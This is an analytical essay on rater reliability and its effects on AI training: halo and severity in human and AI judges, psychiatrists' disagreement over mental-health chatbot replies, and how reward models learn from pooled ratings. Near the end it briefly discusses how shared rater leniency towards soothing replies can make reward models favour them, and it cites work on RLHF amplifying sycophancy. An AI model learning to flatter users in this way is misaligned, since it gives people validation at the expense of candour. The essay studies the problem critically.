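The manufacturer's form had four dimensions, with about 16 questions on each. Differences specific to a dimension, separate from the manager's general level, accounted for at most about 1% of the variation, compared with up to 11% in the other sample. The supervisors had practised on mock assessments, and those in the second sample had to pass a test, but their ratings still mostly reflected a general opinion of the manager. The overlapping empathy scales in Kumar and colleagues' study seem to have the same problem.

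Some of the rater's share may reflect real differences in the manager's performance. One supervisor may know a manager from meetings with clients and another from running a warehouse, and the manager may be better at one than the other. Jackson and colleagues offer a rough projection of how much this could matter, using a figure from assessment centres, where candidates do several exercises and 34% to 38% of the variation in scores reflects differences between the exercises. If the same share of the systematic rater effects is real information about the manager, the reliability of the overall scores rises from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 at the manufacturer, and from 0.49 to 0.66 in the other sample.

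This defence is weaker for raters of AI replies because they all read the same text, although they may still apply different standards to it.

### A formula for severity

Severity is easier to correct than halo, because it moves all of a rater's scores in the same direction. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts how a rater chooses between two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4 out of 5:

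log(P(higher score) / P(lower score)) = ability − severity − difficulty − threshold

The left side is the log-odds of the higher score. On the right, each person rated has an ability, and each rater has a severity. Each dimension has a difficulty, since raters may give high marks for politeness more readily than for insight. Each step on the scale has a threshold, since raters may be more reluctant to go from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4. When raters score texts instead of people, the quality of the text replaces ability.

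Suppose a person has an ability of 1, and difficulty and threshold are both zero. With a lenient rater, whose severity is −1, the log-odds are 1 − (−1) = 2. The odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the rater gives the higher score with a probability of 0.88. With a severe rater, whose severity is 1, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.50. The person would need an ability of 3 to have a 0.88 probability of getting the higher score from the severe rater.

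A computer estimates all of these terms together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. This works only if the raters score some of the same people. If one supervisor scores the day shift and another the night shift, there is no way to tell from the scores whether low marks at night reflect a severe supervisor or weak staff. Severity matters less when one rater chooses between two replies, because it lowers both equally, but halo can still affect the choice.

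The model assumes that a rater is equally severe towards everyone and on every dimension. Halo breaks that assumption, so researchers look for it in the differences between the actual scores and the model's predictions. If a rater who marks an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to mark its argument and structure higher than predicted, an overall impression of the essay may be the cause.

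Correcting for severity does not make raters agree about quality. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model separately to the scores of eight people and those of 17 small AI judges, who had all rated 1,600 summaries of news articles. After correction for severity, the two groups' quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges. The AI judges' scores were particularly hard to predict on consistency, meaning whether a summary was faithful to the article, while the people's were harder to predict on coherence.

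The thresholds can reveal a fault that agreement coefficients miss. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments, to measure how hateful the comments were. On the question about violence, the models agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.76), but the thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment. Across a larger group of 33 models, severity (how high a model's bar is for calling something hateful) correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability, so changing to a more capable judge may also change how strict the ratings are.

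### Twelve AI judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested AI judges for severity, halo and consistency, and fixed the hypotheses before collecting any data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which marks five competencies out of 200 each. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 school essays in English, but the twelfth became unavailable partway through the study. Every judge scored every essay three times, which would be impractical with human raters. The whole study cost about $460.

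The AI judges differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher than human markers had, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a gap of 219 points out of 1,000. The human marks for these essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody knows how severe those markers were, but this does not affect the gap between the two judges. Two trained people had marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The AI judges' averages for the same essays spanned 15 to 33% of the scale. Eleven judges will tend to spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the AI judges' were still 8 to 15 times larger.

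Developers usually choose a judge by checking how well its scores correlate with human scores, but this check would not reveal any of these problems. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 on the Brazilian essays. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, although Claude scored the essays 149 points lower. This difference matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human markers but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite.

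Developers can correct much of the error by comparing a judge's scores with human marks on 100 essays and shifting all of its scores by the average difference. For Nova Lite, this reduced the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter. One reason is that a judge's severity varies between essays. On two of the four sets of English essays, every judge was harsher on stronger essays than on weaker ones. The third set showed no such pattern and the fourth tended towards the reverse, so a developer would have to check each set of essays.

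Sunkavalli also broke down the variation in the Brazilian scores by source. The essays accounted for 57%, the judges' severity for 17%, their views of particular essays for 14% and differences between repeat scores for 8%. The small remainder involved the essay topics. AI judges therefore seem to agree with one another more than the managers' raters did. Sunkavalli thinks the essays' share would probably have been larger, and the judges' smaller, if the study had picked essays without regard to their human marks.

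A new version of a model can judge very differently from the old one. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, severity shifted by more than chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school updated its judge between two terms, its students' scores could rise or fall sharply even if their writing had not changed. A developer who updated a judge in the middle of training would have much the same problem. Sunkavalli had expected agreement with the human marks to stay the same while severity shifted, but agreement changed in four of the five cases. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts in severity.

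Scoring an essay repeatedly and averaging the results makes the score steadier but not more accurate. A judge that is 150 points too severe will still be about 150 points too severe after ten repeats. Much of the variation between repeats came from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Nine of the judges reached the study's consistency threshold of 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two. But when Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained people, the best judge came closer to a trained marker than a second trained marker did on only one of the four English sets.

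### Do AI judges have more halo than people?

Sunkavalli's first answer was yes. After fitting the Rasch model, the study measured how strongly the parts of each judge's scores that the model did not predict were correlated across the five competencies. The correlation averaged 0.26 for the AI judges and 0.15 for the trained people, a difference that just exceeded the margin set in advance. However, the comparison was not fair, because the AI judges had scored Brazilian essays and the people had scored English ones on different dimensions.

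When the AI judges scored the same English essays on the same dimensions as the people, the result reversed, and the judges' median halo was lower than either person's. On one set, it was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge on either set had more halo than the human rater with the higher figure. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that AI judges have more halo than trained people, and regards the question as open. In the first analysis, the human raters' figures were between 0.00 and 0.26, so the measure depends heavily on which other raters are included in the calculation.

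Sunkavalli tested a remedy by having six of the cheaper judges score each of the five competencies in a separate request. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. Trainers have long given human raters similar advice, telling them to score everybody on one quality before starting on the next. The test was small, with 125 essays, and Sunkavalli added it after seeing the main results, but it compared the same judges on the same essays. The main drawback is that each essay takes five requests instead of one.

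These figures come from essays and may not carry over to social skills. The Brazilian markers work from five official competencies, but there is no official standard for consoling a friend. Severity did not carry over well even between the two collections of essays. One judge's severity moved by 0.84 standard deviations of the human scores, and rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judges considerably. A developer who wants to know how severely a judge scores empathy will have to measure it on empathy. Scoring each quality in a separate request is easier to recommend, because it takes little effort to try and the qualities people rate in a supportive reply overlap at least as much as those in an essay.

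### What a panel of judges cannot fix

Developers often use several AI judges and average their scores. If each judge's error has a shared part and a part of its own, and the judges' own parts are unrelated, then the variance of the error in the average of n judges is:

shared variance + (own variance / n)

If half of the error variance is shared by all the judges and half is independent, averaging three judges removes a third of it, and no number of judges can remove more than half. On the Brazilian essays, eleven of the twelve judges were more severe than the human markers, and the average of all twelve would have been 88 points below the human standard. On all four sets of English essays, every judge was more severe than the trained people. Averaging would have hidden the judges' disagreement without removing the severity they shared.

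Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, makes the same argument about biases in what judges favour. Three AI judges from different companies rated 2,500 replies by 25 models, and 151 people rated 300 of them. One of the qualities they rated was verbosity, which included unrequested disclaimers and offers of further help as well as length. Across the 25 models, average verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 for the AI judges and 0.44 for people. Long replies are often verbose, so some correlation is right, but the AI judges seem to rate verbosity mostly by length.

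People may differ less from the AI judges than those two figures suggest. The human raters' average ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even people who judged purely by length would have produced a correlation of only about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31), which is not far above 0.44. The AI judges rated every reply, so noise lowers their figure much less. The average of three AI judges from three companies still depended very closely on length.

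Another of Contreras's results is more relevant to social skills, though less certain. Each of the 25 models also filled in a questionnaire about its own behaviour. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, their answers correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Length and formatting did not explain the difference. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), in one of several possible comparisons, and Contreras calls the result suggestive.

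If this finding holds up, AI judges' ratings and the responses they rate reflect the same notion of a responsive assistant, which partly differs from people's. Adding more AI judges would probably repeat the bias, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Contreras recommends checking AI judges of abstract qualities against human ratings, because another model's output can contain the same bias.

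## When experts disagree, is it error or a difference in standards?

Checking AI judges against human ratings helps only if the human ratings are sound. For conversations about mental health, many developers rely on clinicians' ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that three psychiatrists agreed poorly about AI replies to people in distress. The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflected principled differences rather than measurement error. If they are right, averaging more ratings will not help, because the average may reflect a standard that none of the experts holds.

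### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering risks such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, drinking and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user hints that an after-work routine has become "more... elaborate", while another says outright that they are drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). They had written descriptions of every score and didn't know which model had written each reply.

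| Quality rated | Intraclass correlation | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = none) | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
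| Likelihood of potential harm (5 = none) | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

Researchers usually call reliability below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20 for boundaries, which is how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits and points to professional help. Three other qualities also had negative alphas, but these were so close to zero that they could be due to chance.

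Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Scores differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The average was slightly higher still for hallucinations, and all of these differences are small on a five-point scale. But seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, and clinicians in another study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), most often split between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

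The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A first asked whether each reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided harm. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so failed safe replies that were cold enough to make someone close the chat. C stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another, and wanted the AI to be explicit about its limits.

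### Standards, severity and noise

The scores for boundaries support the researchers' conclusion best. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, which is too regular to be carelessness. In the interview, C explained that to score high, a reply had to include a statement that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More practice might not have brought A and C into agreement.

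The rubric may have caused part of the gap, though. It describes a score of 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role plus a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have scored the reply on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. If the rubric had scored the two separately, A and C might have agreed on both.

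Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. A simpler explanation is that some psychiatrists scored more harshly than others. If two raters gave every reply a 4 and a third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be −0.5, even though no rater's scores rose as another's fell. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was low but positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, if anything, to rise and fall together.

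The harm scores don't fit the researchers' account of C either. C's harm scores were the highest, which the researchers took to mean that C found the replies more harmful, as well as less adequate, than the others did. But a 5 on the rubric means no harm, so C saw the least harm. C was strict about empathy and boundaries but lenient about harm, which is harder to explain by a single clinical outlook. If C misread the scale, that would be an ordinary error. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, which looks like a halo effect.

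Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so we also can't tell whether an outlook belongs to a school of psychiatry or to one person. Nobody has shown that two "safety-first" psychiatrists would agree. The interviews also came after the ratings, when the researchers were looking for explanations of the patterns they had found. Most people can find a principle behind something they have already done, so the outlooks the psychiatrists described may not be what guided their ratings.

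### Would they give the same answer twice?

A standard should survive a second rating, while a slip usually won't. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a model that makes this clear. In simplified form, a rating depends on:

shared answer + rater's own view of this item + item's difficulty + rater's general tendency + momentary noise

As with the two supervisors and their nurses, a single score can't separate a rater's considered view of an item from momentary noise. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each reply only once on a given quality, and they acknowledge that they can't assess how consistently each psychiatrist rated.

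People often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labeled 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and labeled them again two weeks later. Two different people disagreed on 33% of the texts, and people disagreed with their own earlier answers on 26%. Most of the apparent disagreement between people could therefore have been inconsistency. These rates are probably higher than usual because the researchers picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

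Psychiatrists may be more consistent than crowdworkers, but experts can also disagree with themselves. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had experts twice tag errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips. In Italian, the experts' agreement between their own two rounds, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing to 0.19 for a missing name, though some of these figures are based on fewer than 30 tags.

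Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a rule for interpreting such results. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. Their own test did not support the rule. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these labels had no significant relationship with how well raters agreed with themselves or with each other. The two researchers also agreed poorly on the sorting, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Repeat ratings are necessary to tell error from a difference in standards, but they may not be enough.

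A better design also asks raters for reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs and explained each answer. Two months later they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Many answers that had looked like legitimate variation turned out to be errors. But some of the disagreement was real, since the pairs still had an average of 1.5 accepted answers each when annotators reviewed their own work and 1.28 when their colleagues reviewed it.

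Chew and colleagues analysed the same data and found that the source of the errors depended on whose answer counted as correct. Errors depended mainly on the pair of sentences when the consensus was the standard, and ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error. When each annotator was instead checked against their own later verdict, errors depended almost entirely on the annotator.

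To address the complaint that three psychiatrists were too few, Jafari's team polled over 100 at a conference. They split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). Nina Vasan, one of the researchers, calls the disagreement "structural, not just noise". The poll makes it unlikely that the first three psychiatrists were unusual, but it doesn't show that the disagreement is structural, because a hundred people guessing would also split about evenly.

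The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers', namely that A and C had different standards for disclaimers, and perhaps for empathy, where their averages were 1.24 points apart. Nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement came from different standards and how much was noise. Having the psychiatrists rate 60 of the replies again would take a sixth of the original effort and tell us a good deal about that.

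### Bosses, peers and subordinates

Personnel psychologists have had a similar dispute over why bosses, peers and subordinates agree only weakly when they rate the same manager. The groups may be biased in different ways, or the manager may behave differently towards each of them.

The first question was whether the groups have distinct views. Mount and colleagues argued in 1998 that two peers agree about a manager no more than a boss and a peer do, so a "peer perspective" is just one individual's view. Scullen and colleagues later attributed only about 8% of the variation in ratings to the rater's role and more than half to the individual rater. In *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (2010), Hoffman, Lance and colleagues objected that the 1998 analysis had ruled out only the extreme possibility that everyone in the same role has an identical impression of the manager. They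 reanalysed ratings of that study's 2,350 managers and another 22,420, allowing for impressions that partly overlap within a role, and attributed 22% of the variation to role and 55% to the individual rater.

I find the second analysis more convincing, since people in the same role could easily share part of an impression. Ratings also agreed more between neighbouring ranks than between bosses and subordinates, as you would expect if position affects what people see. But in both analyses the individual rater mattered far more than the role.

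Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, argue that if a view shared by raters in the same role is pure bias, it should be unrelated to evidence from outside the ratings. In a study of 261 US Air Force mechanics, they compared the views specific to each type of rater with the mechanics' aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were significant and in the predicted direction, and a study of 1,017 people in six other specialties gave similar results. Among 440 executive MBA students, subordinates' shared view was most closely related to leadership skills and peers' to interpersonal skills.

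This is good evidence against pure bias, but half of the correlations in the first study failed the test. A supervisor who knows that a mechanic did well at technical school may also rate the mechanic higher because of it, which would produce the same correlation. And the test covers only the views that a group shares, so it doesn't support the larger part that is specific to each individual.

The three psychiatrists read the same replies but had to imagine who would receive them, and B remarked that "I might imagine a different person than you do". A fuller description of the user might remove much of this disagreement, which is neither error nor a difference in standards. B also said "There's no blood test for a good response", and Lance's test would be harder to apply here because the users were imaginary and nothing happened to them afterwards.

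### Who should judge empathy?

A person being shown empathy has information about it that an observer lacks. Medical schools can compare the two perspectives because an actor playing the patient and an examiner can both rate the same student's empathy.

In *Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy*, Wright, McKendree and colleagues (2014) compared actors' and examiners' ratings of 133 students in four seven-minute scenarios. The intraclass correlation between actors and examiners was 0.65, and their average scores were almost the same (3.64 and 3.69 out of 5). They agreed much more than the psychiatrists did, and more than the raters in Hepner and colleagues' Geneva study. The actors were very experienced and had training every year, and the examiners assessed the students live instead of from recordings.

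Agreement was highest, at 0.75, when students responded to concerns about a colleague's conduct and lowest, at 0.50, when they assessed a patient's suicide risk. That fits what Jafari and colleagues found, though agreement wasn't clearly lower in the suicide scenario than in the other two.

Wright and colleagues also compared the empathy ratings with marks from other parts of the exam. Students with higher empathy scores lost fewer marks in the part with real patients, where different examiners assessed them (a correlation of −0.38, or −0.29 without one outlier), but they did no better on practical procedures. The ratings therefore seem to measure something more specific than being a good student. The researchers added the actors' and examiners' scores together, so the results don't show which group judged empathy better.

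The same person can also judge a conversation differently as a participant than as an observer. In *Perspective matters* (Prediger and Harendza, 2021), eight actors rated 208 consultations with medical students immediately after playing the patient, and again from video four months later. The second ratings were higher on seven of eight questions. The average rose by 1.68 points out of 5 for attentive listening and by 2.43 for plain language, more than the largest gap between any two of Jafari's psychiatrists. For listening, it rose most for the actor who had played a patient in intense pain.

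Prediger and Harendza conclude that the first ratings are more authentic, because the actors had just felt what the patient would feel. That is plausible, but the second ratings came four months later, when the actors had more experience and were watching videos. The rise of 2.43 points on a five-point scale is so large that they may also have understood the question differently the second time. A control group that rated the videos straight away would have helped separate these explanations.

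The best of the three judges depends on the question. If the question is whether someone felt understood, the recipient's answer should count most. If the question is whether a reply missed a sign of suicide risk, an expert should decide, because the recipient may not realize that it did. Lay observers have neither the recipient's experience nor the expert's training, so the main reason to use them is that they are cheap. A developer who asks all three for a single "empathy" score will get disagreement because the request doesn't specify which question to answer.

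### Averaging, modelling the spread or choosing a standard

Developers should average the ratings if disagreement is mostly error, but if it reflects different standards, the average can describe something neither expert saw. When A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which on the rubric means a partial disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor", even though neither expert might have seen one in the reply. Stanford HAI quotes Jafari as saying that such averaging steers a model "toward no one's ideal at all".

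That is too pessimistic where raters differ only in severity, because averaging then keeps the replies in the right order. But averaging doesn't give every rater equal influence on that order. Among the 332 replies that C gave a 2 for boundaries, the order of the averages depends entirely on A's and B's scores.

A second option is to train a system to predict how each rater, or each type of rater, would score a reply. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, and keeping the ratings from each outlook separate. Developers would at least need to record who gave which rating. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that annotators differed both in how readily they gave a text several emotion labels and in where they drew the line between similar emotions. Neither pattern is visible in a dataset that doesn't identify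 the annotators. The identities also revealed that one annotator had given a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and these gaps caused much of the apparent disagreement.

Modelling the spread of expert judgements doesn't settle which reply the chatbot should send. The operator of a crisis line could give more weight to clinicians whose outlook suits its callers. Jafari and colleagues concede that this doesn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, which can't know whether the next user is curious or in danger. They suggest responding more cautiously or involving a human when experts strongly disagree, which seems sensible even if some of the disagreement is noise.

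The third option is to choose a standard, publish it and defend it. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) drew up safety requirements with clinicians' input and built a set of examples with consensus ratings. Their best AI judge matched the consensus with a kappa of 0.75. This shows that an AI judge can apply a chosen standard fairly consistently, but not that the standard is right.

For disclaimers, I think choosing is best. Whether a chatbot must say that it is not a professional is a decision about how it should behave, and more ratings won't settle it. Once a developer has decided, A and C could probably agree on whether a given reply complies, even if one of them thinks the rule is a mistake. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict rules may put off people who have no other support, while loose ones may lead users to mistake the chatbot's role. A developer who averages the scores also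 chooses between these risks, but doesn't disclose the choice.

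## What does a reward model learn from ratings that disagree?

Most developers pool all the raters' choices and fit one reward model to them, which amounts to averaging the raters' judgments, even if no one intended that. The result depends on why the raters disagree. Raters' independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but a mistake that most raters share becomes part of the reward.

### Independent errors average out

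The first developers to train language models on human choices worked with raters who often disagreed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which people chose between four texts at a time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task (guessing would give 25%). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers choosing the better of two summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other no more often. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both of these studies, since raters chose between two options.

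Training on such choices worked anyway, partly because pooling removes independent errors. If one rater's reliability is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.30, then 30% of the variation in one rater's scores reflects what raters have in common, and 70% is that rater's own error. Averaging ten raters' scores leaves the shared 30 unchanged and cuts the 70 to a tenth, which is 7. The reliability of the average is 30 / (30 + 7), or 0.81. With thirty raters, it would be 0.93.

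Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this on ratings of how similar two words are. They collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs, then repeated this with new ratings. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.57 and averages of 13 had 0.94, almost exactly what the formula predicts. They complain that researchers who use averaged labels often report only the reliability of a single rating, which understates how reliable their data is. Majority votes also help. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

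A reward model can get much of the benefit of several labels per pair from just one. It learns patterns that hold across thousands of pairs and many raters, and one rater's mistake on one pair doesn't fit those patterns. The model can therefore be more consistent than any of the raters who trained it.

Even an AI judge that has not learned from a particular group's ratings can match the group's average better than its individual members do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's agency, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 replies. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 and the crowdworkers' average score, but 0.32 between individual crowdworkers and the average of the others. The comparison slightly favours o3 because its target average includes one more person's scores, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

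### Shared errors do not

High reliability can also come from a shared mistake. Suppose a rater's score is the sum of three unrelated things: the skill in the reply, a heuristic all raters share (such as a liking for warmth), and the rater's own error. Suppose also that their variances across many replies are 1, 0.5 and 2.

A second rater's scores would also reflect both the skill and the heuristic, so both count towards reliability. With ten raters, the variance of the error falls to 0.2, and the reliability is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.2), or 0.88. But only the skill is worth rewarding, and the average score's correlation with skill is the square root of 1 / 1.7, or 0.77.

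| Number of raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Going from ten raters to a hundred would cost a developer ten times as much and raise the correlation with skill from 0.77 to 0.81, and no number of raters would raise it above 0.82. In practice, the developer sees only how reliable the ratings are, because nobody has a separate measurement of the skill. A shared heuristic would also explain why averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap with the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy.

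Choices between two replies can go wrong in the same way. In the quarrel about the birthday dinner, suppose the candid reply is better by 0.5 on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters who judged only quality would choose it 62% of the time. If they also add 0.8 to the soothing reply because it validates the user, that reply leads by 0.3, and they choose the candid one only 43% of the time.

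Collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. From 100 labels, a developer would typically estimate the soothing reply's lead at 0.3, give or take 0.4, which leaves some room for doubt. With 10,000 labels, the margin would shrink to 0.04. Majority voting has the same problem. One rater picks the soothing reply 57% of the time, a majority of 11 raters picks it about 69% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 93% of the time.

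### Which rater effects cancel

Some rater errors do no harm even if every rater shares them. Severity, for instance, lowers the ratings of both replies in a comparison equally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores for replies to the same message, so adding 5 to all of those scores would not change any comparison.

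A judge's severity also makes no difference when developers train a model by comparing each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same message. If a lenient AI judge gives three replies 6, 7 and 8, and a severe one gives them 3, 4 and 5, both judges place the replies one point below the average, at the average and one point above it. The model would learn the same thing from either judge. Severity does matter if the developer splits the group between the two judges, because a reply could then score higher than the others just by being assigned to the lenient judge.

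Leniency towards one kind of content does not cancel out when replies are compared, because it raises only some of their scores. If the judge adds 3 points for soothing replies, and the reply that deserved a 6 is soothing, it gets a 9 and ranks highest of the three.

| Rater effect | In one rater's comparison | In many raters' pooled choices |
|---|---|---|
| Equal severity towards every reply | Cancels | Cancels |
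| Careless slips | Remain | Average out |
| Personal tastes that differ at random | Remain | Average out |
| Shared leniency towards warm or long replies | Remains | Remains |

In Sunkavalli's study, AI judges' views of particular essays affected the scores almost as much as their general severity did. Only the severity would cancel out in training of this kind, so a developer who recalibrates a judge's severity before training may be fixing the less harmful error.

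### When the model cannot see who is rating

Raters' personal tastes often differ systematically rather than at random. A reward model usually receives the message and the reply but not the rater's identity, so it cannot learn that one psychiatrist wants a disclaimer and another doesn't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects the rater's choice but that the model doesn't see "hidden context". It can include the rater's income, the day of the week or the rater's instructions.

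They prove that the reward model ranks replies by their average value to the raters if hidden context only adds noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every reply. In general, however, it ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each reply by how often it beats the other replies on average.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose raters compare a candid, a soothing and a curt reply to the same message. Sixty per cent rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the soothing reply first, the curt one second and the candid one last. The candid reply beats each rival 60% of the time. The soothing reply beats the candid one 40% of the time and the curt one every time, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the candid one. Without the curt reply, the candid one would have won, so the outcome depends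 partly on which other replies the developer included.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grants makes 80% of the students worse off by 0.1 points each and the other 20% better off by 5 points each. The average student gains 0.92 points, but the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so the model learns to leave it out. A chatbot could likewise learn not to ask about suicidal thoughts if most users find the question slightly intrusive and a few badly need it.

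Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot solve this problem in general. Numerical scores can solve it because they record how strongly raters feel, and a model that fits them by ordinary regression recovers the average benefit. But this method assumes that raters mean the same thing by a 5, and it gives the most influence to people with extreme opinions.

When raters disagree about which of two replies is better, a reward model should at least give the replies similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that reward models often don't. They studied two collections of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Agreement was low, with weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39, and raters clearly disagreed about which reply was better in 39% and 24% of the pairs. On HelpSteer2,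 a reward model trained on the aggregated labels scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem. One possible reason is that a model that has learned to favor longer replies will also favor them when raters are split over length.

Length was the most common source of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the disputed pairs and identified verbosity as a cause in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters to judge the pairs again, so some of the apparent differences in taste could be inconsistency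 in the raters' own judgments.

The problem is probably worse for social skills than for factual questions, because there are usually several good ways to console someone. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people in ten would prefer each reply in a small test of 150 examples. An older reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several.

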